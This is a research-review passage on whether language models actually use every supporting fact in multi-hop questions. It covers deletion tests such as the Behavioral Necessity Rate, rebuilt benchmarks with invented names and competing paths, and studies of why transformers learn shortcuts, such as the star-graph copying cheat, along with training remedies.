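### Which parts of the structure do models use?

The best-supported finding is that models use the facts containing the answer and the names that identify relations. In *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), researchers replaced column headers with arbitrary tokens. The accuracy of a model trained on the original headers fell from 99.5% to 83.2%. A model trained on arbitrary headers scored above 99% on both versions, even though the test tokens were not in its training data. The first model had apparently learned to rely on particular words. In *TrustDABench*, by contrast, replacing a header with a synonym did little harm,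 so current models can evidently handle a new name if its meaning is clear.

Models differ in whether they use the relations between entities or just the entities' names. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) gave three models small graphs about battery materials and asked them to propose solutions to 100 research problems. In one condition, they shuffled the relations. One measure checks whether a proposal uses concepts in the roles the graph gives them, such as treating an additive as the remedy and not the cause. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.187 higher with the real graph than with the shuffled one. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.010 higher with the real graph, and Mistral-7B scored 0.080 lower.

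Much of each graph was redundant. The eight most relevant of a graph's 15 to 18 triples often led to proposals close to those from the full graph, and randomly chosen triples also recovered much of the effect. This agrees with the finding that question-answering models can answer without most of what surrounds the path. But the task had no single correct answer, so the scores measure how much the graph shaped a proposal, not whether the proposal would work.

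Models are much worse at using structure that limits which data count as evidence. Of the changes in *TrustDABench* that should not affect the answer, adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations was the most damaging for every model. The models often included these rows in their calculations anyway. Rearranging the data across spreadsheet pages was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models. After changes that should not affect the answer, Claude Sonnet 5, the most stable model, failed 9.1% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and GPT-5.5 failed 13.2%. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, because the measure counts only questions that a model had already answered correctly once.

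Pointing out a table's errors to a model does not necessarily help it answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues marked every relevant error in 154 tables and told the models to correct the value if the table allowed it, or otherwise to leave out the row. The models were about as accurate as they had been on the unmarked tables. When the researchers corrected the errors themselves, models using code scored 39 to 59 points higher than they had with the marked errors.

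## Do correct answers survive the loss of a supporting fact?

On the usual multi-hop benchmarks, most correct answers survive the loss of a supporting fact. Tao and colleagues took questions that three models from 2026 had answered correctly, deleted one piece of supporting evidence at a time, and asked again. The models still gave the right answer after 73–83% of the deletions. When the team rebuilt one benchmark so that every supporting fact mattered, that figure fell to about 6%. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference comes mainly from the questions.

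### One passage was often enough

Doubts about whether multi-hop questions require combining paragraphs go back to HotpotQA. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two *gold* ones that the question writer worked from and eight distractors that share words with the question. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) ran BERT, an early transformer, on each paragraph separately, so it could not combine them. They kept the answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. This scored an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best multi-hop system they listed.

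One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended first step is to identify the animal as the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and that paragraph gives the former name.

People could also often answer without one of the supporting paragraphs. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak to make both necessary, usually because they contained nothing else of the type the question asked for. Another 26 included a condition that the reader could ignore, 8 needed only one step, and 4 had faulty answers.

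Better distractors helped only to a limited extent. When the team chose distractor paragraphs that misled the single-paragraph model, its score fell to 46.8, but retraining it on similar paragraphs brought the score back up to 60.1.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote distractors to counter keyword matching. In 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled, a model could find the answer by matching a few keywords. One question required finding the company where a singer had once worked, then the city where it was headquartered. None of the original distractors mentioned a headquarters, so a model could search for that word and ignore the singer. Jiang and Bansal copied the paragraph about the company, changed the city from Mumbai to Delhi, and gave the company another name. The copy matched the keywords but had nothing to do with the singer. Adding such copies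 lowered a standard model's exact-match score from 42.3% to 26.7%.

### Showing the model half the evidence at a time

These tests showed that models could take shortcuts, but not how much of a model's score depended on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduced a way to estimate this by looking for *disconnected reasoning*, in which a model finds each fact separately and never uses one to choose the other. In one example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. The intended reasoning is to find the year, 1947, and then look for a country that became independent in it. But a model can ignore the year and still answer India, because the passages give no other country's independence date.

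For the film question, their test would work like this:

1. Remove "Film A, directed by, P" and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back, remove "P, born in, City C", and record both again.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence.

If that answer is City C, the model could reach it without seeing the two facts together. With three or more supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and the model passes if it succeeds on any one of them. For each question, the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on this test counts as disconnected reasoning. The rest of its ordinary score counts as reasoning that connects the facts.

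XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that came from connecting facts. A much simpler model got about as many points from connecting facts, so nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues also checked the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and the test correctly attributed almost all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning.

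They acknowledged that the test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. Such a model can answer without seeing that fact, and the test penalises it for this even if it connects the facts properly. This is a bigger problem with current models, which learn far more facts in training.

### Harder questions

The same four researchers then built a benchmark meant to rule out disconnected reasoning. *MuSiQue* (2021) joins single-hop questions when one relies on the answer to another. As *ConRAG* (2026) describes the procedure, the answer to the first question has to be a named entity in the second. The researchers kept a combination only if nobody could answer a later part without the answer to the part before it. One such question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The questions have two to four hops, and each comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors chosen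 to be difficult. But a later model that already knows where Billy Giles died may not need every step of that question, even though the question passed the check in 2021.

EUREQA, a 2023 benchmark, removed a different kind of help by replacing useful names in its questions with descriptions. A question might mention "Film A" and identify it through an actor, who was identified through a television series, and so on for up to five layers. Li and colleagues, the team behind the Leonardo DiCaprio example, gave models no passages, so the models had to rely on recall at every step. The remaining names could lead them to a wrong answer, as "Eden" may have led to Adam Sandler.

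An early 2023 version of GPT-4, shown two worked examples, correctly answered 76.0% of the one-layer questions and 61.9% of the five-layer ones. Two doctoral students averaged 95% on 50 of the five-layer questions. The students could search a database, so the comparison is uneven, but giving GPT-4 candidate entities from the same database left its accuracy at 62.0%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

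GPT-4 did better when the names in a question were closer in meaning to the answer. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on association. That is plausible, but closely related names also carry more information about the answer, so a model that reasoned through each layer with an imperfect memory might show the same pattern.

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, returned to HotpotQA and argued that the earlier fake paragraphs were too easy to dismiss because nothing linked them to the rest of the text. They used pairs of fake paragraphs that together formed a complete false chain. One question asks how many people fit in the arena where an ice hockey team played its *home* games. The first fake paragraph names a different arena for the team's *playoff* games, and the second gives that arena's capacity. A model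 that overlooks the word "home" can connect the two paragraphs correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Such pairs lowered the F1 of GPT-4-era models by up to 45% of its original value. These models mostly ignored misleading keywords, so they failed differently from the 2019 systems. The lower score shows that the questions became harder, but not whether the answers that remain correct depend on the supporting facts.

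### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues measure that dependence directly. They give a model the full context and keep only the questions it answers correctly. They then remove the evidence for one hop, ask the same question again, put the evidence back, and move on to the next hop. The *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR) is the share of removals that make the answer wrong, averaged first within each question and then across questions:

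BNR = (1 / |I⁺|) · Σᵢ (1 / |Hᵢ|) · Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

I⁺ is the set of questions answered correctly with the full context, and Hᵢ is the set of supporting facts tested for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model is still right without fact h, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model faces four questions:

| Question | Right with full context? | Removals that made it wrong | Question's average |
|---|---|---|---|
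| Where was Film A's director born? | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| A three-hop question | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Another two-hop question | Yes | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| A question it gets wrong | No | Not counted | – |

The BNR is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 50%. Pooling all seven removals would give 4/7, or 57%, because the three-hop question would then count for more than the others.

Deleting any text might change a model's answer, so as a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of background text instead of a supporting fact.

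### What three recent models needed

They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. One of these was 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions about Wikipedia. The other two contain false chains: the set by Bhuiya and colleagues, and FalseCoTQA, which adds misleading chains of reasoning to MuSiQue questions. These are averages over the three models:

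| Benchmark | Accuracy, full context | Background removed | One supporting fact removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

Deleting background made almost no difference on the three ordinary benchmarks, so losing evidence had an effect beyond that of deleting text, though a surprisingly small one.

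For comparison, a model that knew nothing from training and read only the passage that states the answer would fail only when that passage was removed. Its BNR would be 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop questions and 25% on four-hop questions, which averages about 41% on this sample of MuSiQue questions.

The real models scored 27.4%, well below the score of a reader that uses only the last step. Even if deleting the other passages had no effect, the models would still have given the correct answer about a third of the time after losing the passage that stated it. Those answers must have come from memory, another part of the text, or guessing.

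The lower figures for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA do not necessarily mean that models take more shortcuts on those benchmarks. Tao and colleagues deleted a whole supporting paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences under one title for the other two, so the rest of the article's text could still reveal the fact. Both benchmarks also include questions that compare two things, and a model that guesses between the two has an even chance of being right.

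On the questions with plausible distractors, the three models were right 87.8% of the time with the full context, so complete false chains no longer seem to be much of an obstacle. The BNR was still only 48.9%, so the models still gave the correct answer after about half of the deletions.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues next rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions, using a method they call REALHOP. It makes three changes.

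It first replaces the people, places and works in the question and its supporting facts with invented ones. In one example, the question concerns a manuscript by a man's son and the museum that displays it. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, and the museum becomes Harbor Museum. The model cannot have learned the invented facts in training. The original passages stay in the prompt as background, with their names unchanged.

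The second change splits some facts into parts that only work together. For example, the text might state that the manuscript *Winter Letters* is entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and separately that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum, instead of stating directly that the manuscript is there. In the main test, the experimenters delete the paragraph that contains both parts.

The third change adds a complete competing path for each step. Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, but Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A model that looks for a relative, a manuscript and a museum now finds two answers, and only the word "son" distinguishes them. The film graph already has such a path, since the facts about Q lead from Film A to City D just as the facts about P lead from Film A to City C.

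AI models write the new facts and sentences. Automated checks and model reviews are used to find mistakes, such as another path that also leads to a correct answer. Human annotators accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. The deletion tests came afterwards and did not affect which questions were kept.

The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with the full context stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. The rise was just as large among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so easier or harder questions dropping out of the calculation cannot explain it. Between 64% and 70% of the models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path.

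Deleting background text also affects answers to the rebuilt questions slightly more than answers to the originals. Of the answers that were correct with the full context, 97–98% stayed correct on the original questions and 90–93% on the rebuilt ones. A few points of the new BNR may therefore come from deleting text of any kind, but this effect is much smaller than that of removing a supporting fact, which left only about 6% correct.

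### Memory or weak competition?

The three changes happened together, so the overall rise does not show which mattered. Tao and colleagues separated them on 73 questions, using two kinds of competing path. A *strict* path departs from the question at exactly one chosen step and matches it everywhere else. A *flexible* path may depart at a later step instead, and the checks may leave only part of it in the text. They also measured accuracy but not BNR for six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, because those models got too few of the hardest questions right.

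| Version of the questions | BNR, newer models | Accuracy, newer models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3% | 94.9% | 65.5% |
| Renamed and rewritten | 57.9% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| With flexible paths | 85.2% | 89.8% | 34.2% |
| With strict paths | 86.8% | 87.9% | 25.3% |
| With both | 91.3% | 82.8% | 19.5% |

Renaming and rewriting raised BNR by 35 points, and the competing paths raised it by another 33. It is reasonable to attribute half of the original gap to weak competition, but attributing the other half to recall from memory needs some care.

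Inventing new names blocks recall and also makes any duplicate evidence useless. If another paragraph in the prompt repeated a supporting fact about Alan Reed, it would not help answer a question about Evan Hale. The 35 points therefore combine the effects of memory and duplicate evidence, and perhaps of rewriting the facts. They are better read as an upper limit on the effect of memory, at least when the changes come in this order. Nobody tested competing paths with the real names left in.

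Other evidence suggests that memory played a large part. GPT-4 had an F1 of 82.3 on questions about ordinary Wikipedia passages but only 62.8 on *CofCA*, a benchmark whose passages contradict the real facts. The two sets of questions were not matched, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. A more direct check is to ask the questions without any passages. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *NOVELHOPQA* for 800 questions about public-domain novels, and accuracy was low even though models could easily have seen the novels in training.

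The effect of weak competition is easier to estimate. In the renamed version, deleting the last fact should nearly always make the answer wrong, because the invented answer appears nowhere else. For this mix of questions, that alone would produce a BNR of about 41%. The rest of the 57.9% must come from deleting earlier facts, which implies that those deletions made the answer wrong only about 29% of the time. When the text contains both kinds of competing path, the same calculation gives a rate of about 85%.

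When the text contained only one invented museum, the models could usually name it even if the text didn't say whose manuscript it held. Using unfamiliar facts therefore does not remove the weakness that Min and colleagues found in 2019, when the only animal mentioned in ten paragraphs revealed the answer.

The earlier models lost 39 points of accuracy when the competing paths appeared, and the newer ones lost 10. On the hardest version, the newer models were right 82.8% of the time, against 19.5% for the earlier ones. The newer models' correct answers also nearly always depended on each supporting fact. These models can therefore follow a chain when the question leaves no easier way to answer, so a low BNR on the original questions doesn't mean they lack that ability.

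### The same test in long documents

Tao and colleagues also wrote 216 questions about invented facts and scattered those facts and their competitors through long documents. The prompts ranged from about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Sixteen models answered each question three times. For comparison, the models also took the 216 multiple-choice questions that originally came with the documents, from a benchmark called LongBench v2. These are the results for eight of them:

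| Model | Original questions | New questions | Rank on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 82.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 64.5% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8% | 52.6% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1% | 41.2% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.0% | 30.2% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 29.5% | 12 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5% | 26.4% | 15 |

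The sixteen models scored within 14 points of each other on the original questions, but their scores spanned 56.5 points on the new ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first place to twelfth. The answer format does not explain the wider spread, because scores still ranged from 35.2% to 94.4% when the new questions were also multiple choice, with the ends of three competing paths as the wrong options.

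BNR on these questions was 96.5–98.1% for the three models in the main audit. Those models ranked seventh, eleventh and fifteenth here, so the audit provides little evidence about how the strongest models behave. They also got most of the long-document questions wrong, and BNR covers only the ones they got right. The wrong answers could just as easily come from failing to find a fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens as from choosing the wrong path.

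Spare evidence is also common in long documents. In a separate test on 100 LongBench v2 questions, the team blanked out a random fifth of the text, three times for each question. Of the correct answers, 75–82% stayed correct in all three rounds, compared with about 51% (0.8³) expected if every answer depended on a single place in the document. On the 216 questions in the ranking, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 1–2 points for the originals and by 11–24 points for the new ones.

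### What a surviving answer shows

If a model still answers City C after losing "Film A, directed by, P", it did not need that triple, but it may have used it when it was there. Similarly, a person who already knew the director's name might read it in the prompt, but would give the same answer if someone crossed it out. Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the hop internally.

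An answer can also survive a deletion without any fault in the model's reasoning, because the text may contain a shorter route to the answer or state the same fact twice. If two passages both name the director, a model that reads carefully and knows nothing about the film can still answer after either one is deleted, so each passage looks unnecessary. Deleting both would show that the model depends on them. The 81 questions that the team took from FRAMES, a benchmark built on whole Wikipedia articles, may show this effect. Their BNR was only 7–8%, but each deletion removed a short quoted passage and mostly left the rest of the article in place.

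Some correct answers also survive because the prompt encourages guessing. The models had to answer from the passages and output only the answer, with no suggestion that they could decline. A model that loses the fact about the director and sees two birthplaces will pick the right one half the time by chance. If it declined instead, every such deletion would count as a failure and its BNR would be higher, even though it had read the facts in the same way. Canedo's experiments with graphs showed that a prompt's wording strongly affects recall, so a stricter instruction might raise BNR on the ordinary benchmarks too.

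A high BNR shows that each supporting fact affected the answer, but not that the model took the steps in order. A model could compare two complete paths at the end and reject the one with "nephew" in it, without first working out who the son was. For most practical purposes this would hardly matter, because the answer would still depend on the right facts.

Trivedi and colleagues proposed a test that is fairer to models that have memorised many facts. It includes versions of each question with a supporting fact missing, and a model gets credit only if it also identifies that those versions lack the evidence. A model that learned about City C in training can still pass if it identifies that the passages no longer establish who directed the film. They trained XLNet to do as well as possible without connecting facts, and it reached an F1 of 59.8 on the ordinary HotpotQA questions and 40.7 on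 this version. Current models might do worse on the test than their accuracy suggests, since they rarely identified missing columns in the spreadsheet experiments.

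## Why do transformers learn shortcuts, and what training discourages them?

Training rewards a transformer for correct predictions, whatever method produces them. If an easy rule predicts most of the training text correctly, the remaining errors may be too weak a signal for the model to learn the full chain of steps. The clearest evidence for this comes from small models trained on artificial data. Researchers generated every training example in these experiments, whereas outsiders rarely know what data a large commercial model was trained on.

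### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle that is simple to solve backwards but that ordinary training fails to teach. Several separate paths lead out from a central node. The prompt lists every link in random order, then names the start (always the centre) and the goal (the end of one path). The model has to write out the path between them. A small graph might have two paths:

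- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 2 → 8

If the goal is 8, the answer is "7, 5, 2, 8". The only difficult choice is between 3 and 5. Working backwards from 8 shows that 5 is correct, because only 2 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 2. The film graph has the same shape, with Film A in the centre and a city at the end of each path. But the film question includes the first link to take ("directed by"), while here the model has to work it out from the goal.

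Language models normally learn by *teacher forcing*, predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. When the model learns to predict 2, it already has "7, 5" as input. It can find the link that starts with 5 and copy the other end, without using the goal. It can then predict 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

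The model soon learns to predict every node except the first by copying. It then has to learn the first choice from that one node alone, which is much harder because it must trace several links back from the goal internally. A procedure with one wrong step will usually give the wrong node, just as one with every step wrong would. If the model could apply any of ten operations at each of four steps, it would have to find one combination out of 10,000 with no sign of progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer this as an argument and acknowledge exceptions. For example, the search would be far easier for a model that already tended to repeat one operation.

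They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of paths that two of the models got entirely right. Each path had four nodes after the centre:

| Model and training | Two paths | Five paths | Ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of path | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-2 Large, ordinary | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
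| GPT-2 Large, path reversed | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Small GPT, ordinary | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Small GPT, earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small GPT, path reversed | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |

With ordinary training, the models did no better than chance. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way. To check that copying caused the failure, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node. On these graphs, the models followed the path from that node to its end 96–100% of the time, even when it led away from the goal.

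Such a model uses real links from the prompt, though its mistake is easy to misread as a failure to use the facts. It can follow a path but hasn't learned how to choose one. This cheat differs from the shortcuts described earlier because it relies on part of the answer that is visible only during training.

Reversing the path removes the difficult choice, since every node has only one node leading to it. The other remedy, *teacherless training*, replaces the earlier nodes of the answer with a dummy token, so the model has nothing to copy from. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. But this method often made the task too hard to learn. GPT-2 Large scored zero when the graph had two longer paths, each with 19 nodes after the centre, and Mamba scored zero on every graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*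 (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently.

### Predicting more than one token

A gentler change is to make the model predict several future tokens at once during training. In the example, a model that has seen only "7" must predict both 5 and 2, and it can't find 2 by copying from 5. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. The trained model still wrote its answer one token at a time.

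They then used tree-shaped graphs that branch at every step, so that copying could no longer identify the next node. Ordinary training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. The copying cheat therefore explains the complete failure on star graphs but not all of the advantage of multi-token prediction. In a simplified two-layer model, multi-token prediction trained the first layer to find the goal and the second to find the node that leads to it.

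Multi-token prediction also helped on the logic task 3-SAT, where accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. The gain on Countdown, a number puzzle, was much smaller (60.3% to 64.9%). Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use a form of this training. It may have a drawback, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra token-level objectives made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse.

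These experiments measured only accuracy, but high accuracy on the star graphs is also good evidence that the models used the supplied links. The node labels are random and the model has to write the whole path, so it can't do much better than chance from memory.

### Arithmetic without written steps

The order of the facts can also determine whether a model learns to work through them step by step or to take a shortcut. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, c=?". The model had to answer without writing any steps. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so there are 23 possible answers.

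When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every new problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Lin and colleagues found that it calculated one step at a time and passed the result on. When they limited its attention to the current step, it could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once it could also attend to the previous step.

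A model trained on the same problems with the steps shuffled got only 37–43% of five-step problems right. Most of its errors were on problems that subtracted a variable. With the steps in random order, it solved 90% of five-step problems with no such subtraction, 9% of those with one, and 2–3% of those with more than one. Random guessing would get about 4%.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model ignores the variables and combines the numbers. In the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct answer, 9, regardless of the order of the steps. If the second step is "b=3−a" instead, the minus sign applies to the whole result of the first step, and the shortcut fails. The model trained on ordered steps did only slightly worse on these problems, so they are not much harder for a model with the right method.

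The makeup of the training data supports this explanation. Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴) had no such subtraction. The model's success on those problems accounts for most of its overall score. But the model learned the shortcut even though the shortcut failed on about two-thirds of the five-step training problems. Using more data or a different model did not remove the pattern.

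The model could succeed on ordered steps without keeping track of which variable was which, because the value needed at each step always came from the step before. With shuffled steps, it had to find the next step before it could calculate anything.

### Two hops with distractors

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to the film question. Each prompt contained five chains of two facts each, such as Film A → P and P → City C. The prompt then named the start of one chain, and the model had to give its end. The chains could be interleaved, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. The team used a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, small enough for them to trace how it worked.

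For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five ends at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. These are the two methods that Guo and colleagues found, in terms of the film example:

| Layer | While guessing | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First | Marks P as coming after Film A, and City C as coming after P | Does the same |
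| Second | Collects, for each entity that ends a fact, the earlier entities that start one | Uses the mark to go from Film A in the question to P |
| Third | Attends equally to every entity that ends a fact, and cancels those that also start one | Uses P to find City C |

The guessing method rules out P and Q because each ends one fact and starts another. That leaves the cities, but the method doesn't use the film in the question to pick the right one. The later method follows the two hops in order.

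This also helps check how to read Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR). While the model is guessing, its third layer spreads attention evenly over ten entities, two of which are on the answer path. The path's share is 0.20, so the layer's SSR is −0.60. After the jump, nearly all of the attention is on the correct end, and SSR approaches +1. In this model, a high score is a sign that it has learned to use the supporting facts. This is only one layer of a tiny model, but the researchers know which method produced the attention.

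Guo and colleagues next tested Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, on short texts with invented names. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. Afterwards, it gave the correct answer a high probability even when a prompt had four distracting chains.

Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama also switched from guessing to following the hops. The results fit this, since a model that follows the hops can ignore any number of other chains. But their evidence for Llama is its output probabilities, which a different internal method could also produce, and they did not trace its attention heads as they did in the small model.

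### Path reuse and path compression

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, an ICML paper by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes two ways memory can interfere with a chain of reasoning. In *path reuse*, the model follows a link that it learned in training but that is not in the prompt. In *path compression*, it skips intermediate nodes on paths it has often seen.

In an experiment on path reuse, a new transformer had to find paths through a ten-node graph using only the links given in each prompt, which were some of the graph's links. Early in training, it often used links that existed in the full graph but were missing from the prompt. Training on 20% of roughly four million examples eventually corrected this, but with 0.1% the error persisted even though the training loss kept falling. Models made a similar error in the football-database experiment, where they sometimes replaced altered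 facts with real ones.

The path-compression experiments used graphs of 1,000 nodes and left the links out of the prompt, so the model had to rely on memory. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% but then fell as training continued. It fell from 100% to 98% on a graph with ten tightly connected communities, and from 97% to 85% on one with 50. The most common error, jumping to a node three hops away, became more frequent with further training. The jumps tended to skip sparsely connected nodes that bridge two communities.

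Dai and colleagues suggest that the model learns which nodes appear on the same path but loses information about which are directly linked. If Film A, P and City C often appear together in training, the model can come to predict City C more strongly than P after Film A. Adding layers did not prevent this, and it also happened in other transformer designs.

They then had Gemini turn paths through a graph of people into 80-word stories, and trained new models on them. These models kept more of the intermediate people early in training than later. This makes it more plausible that compression happens with ordinary text. But a story that leaves someone out doesn't necessarily claim a false relationship, so the result is weaker than the one for graphs.

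### Do large pretrained models behave the same way?

The general lesson probably applies more widely than the particular failures. A model that can already follow a path may not have to learn how from a single difficult token. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they note that earlier training on similar problems could make theirs solvable. They also do not know whether the failure affects ordinary text generation, but they suspect it affects tasks such as planning a story's ending.

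The failure also depends on whether the model reads the graph from the prompt or has memorised it. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise one very large star graph instead of reading a new graph each time. The models learned every link separately but saw only some of the complete paths, and they could then find paths they had never seen in full. Their internal representations of nodes reflected how far apart the nodes were in the graph, which turned a long search into something closer to a single step. Models may therefore chain facts from memory more easily than facts from a prompt, at least in symbolic tasks like this one.

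Lin and colleagues found their arithmetic pattern in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the models answered without writing out steps. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables but only about 30% of those with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This suggests a similar shortcut, but the team could not examine GPT-4o's internal calculations.

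Newer models were highly accurate on Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions, so they clearly do more than guess between the ends of chains. But most of their errors still matched the end of a competing path, which suggests that a weaker form of the same problem may remain.

Path compression is the hardest result to apply to large models. In the graph experiments, Dai and colleagues measured training in steps of seven full passes through the data, so the decline came after the same data had been repeated many times. A large model may also see a common fact many times, but usually in different wording and among much other text.

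### Examples in which the shortcut fails

An obvious remedy is to train on examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Guo and colleagues did this by adding a second chain, so a model could no longer answer by naming the only possible end. They measured accuracy without deleting any facts. Because the names were invented and the model had to choose between similar chains, consistently high accuracy still suggests that it used the connection between the two hops.

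The table model that learned from arbitrary column headers is another success of this kind, because it could no longer rely on familiar words to choose a column. Lin and colleagues' results show the limits of the approach, since their model saw many examples that contradicted its shortcut but did not learn the full method.

The proportion and order of training examples may also matter. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers first memorised facts and later, suddenly, learned to combine them. They learned to combine facts faster when the training data had a higher ratio of conclusions drawn from several facts to single facts. The data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, but starting with easier examples reduced it considerably.

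*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that standard transformers usually plan well on paths they saw in training but do much worse when they have to join pieces of different paths. Adding complete paths to the training data may therefore improve a model's score without teaching it to build new paths.

### Rewards that check the evidence

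Training can also reward the steps as well as the answer. Dai and colleagues tried to repair models with path compression by giving them more examples of correct paths or by using reinforcement learning to reward valid links. Rewarding valid links was more reliable and raised accuracy by up to about 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for more examples. They counted a path as correct only if every link existed, so accuracy measured the steps themselves. But the links were in the model's memory, so the result does not show whether the model would use evidence in a prompt.

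*PathRouter* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for their own evidence. It trains them to search a knowledge graph several times before answering. Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce recall from memory. In one example, a model had to find the salary of the governor of a writer's home state. It searched repeatedly without finding the figure but still gave the right answer, $122,160, which would earn full reward if only the answer counted.

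PathRouter sorts each attempt into one of four classes, according to whether the answer is right and whether the search found the evidence:

| Answer | Evidence found? | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1.0 | The whole attempt was good |
| Right | No | 0.5 | The model may have used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.3 | The search was useful, even though the answer was wrong |
| Wrong | No | 1.0 | Both parts failed |

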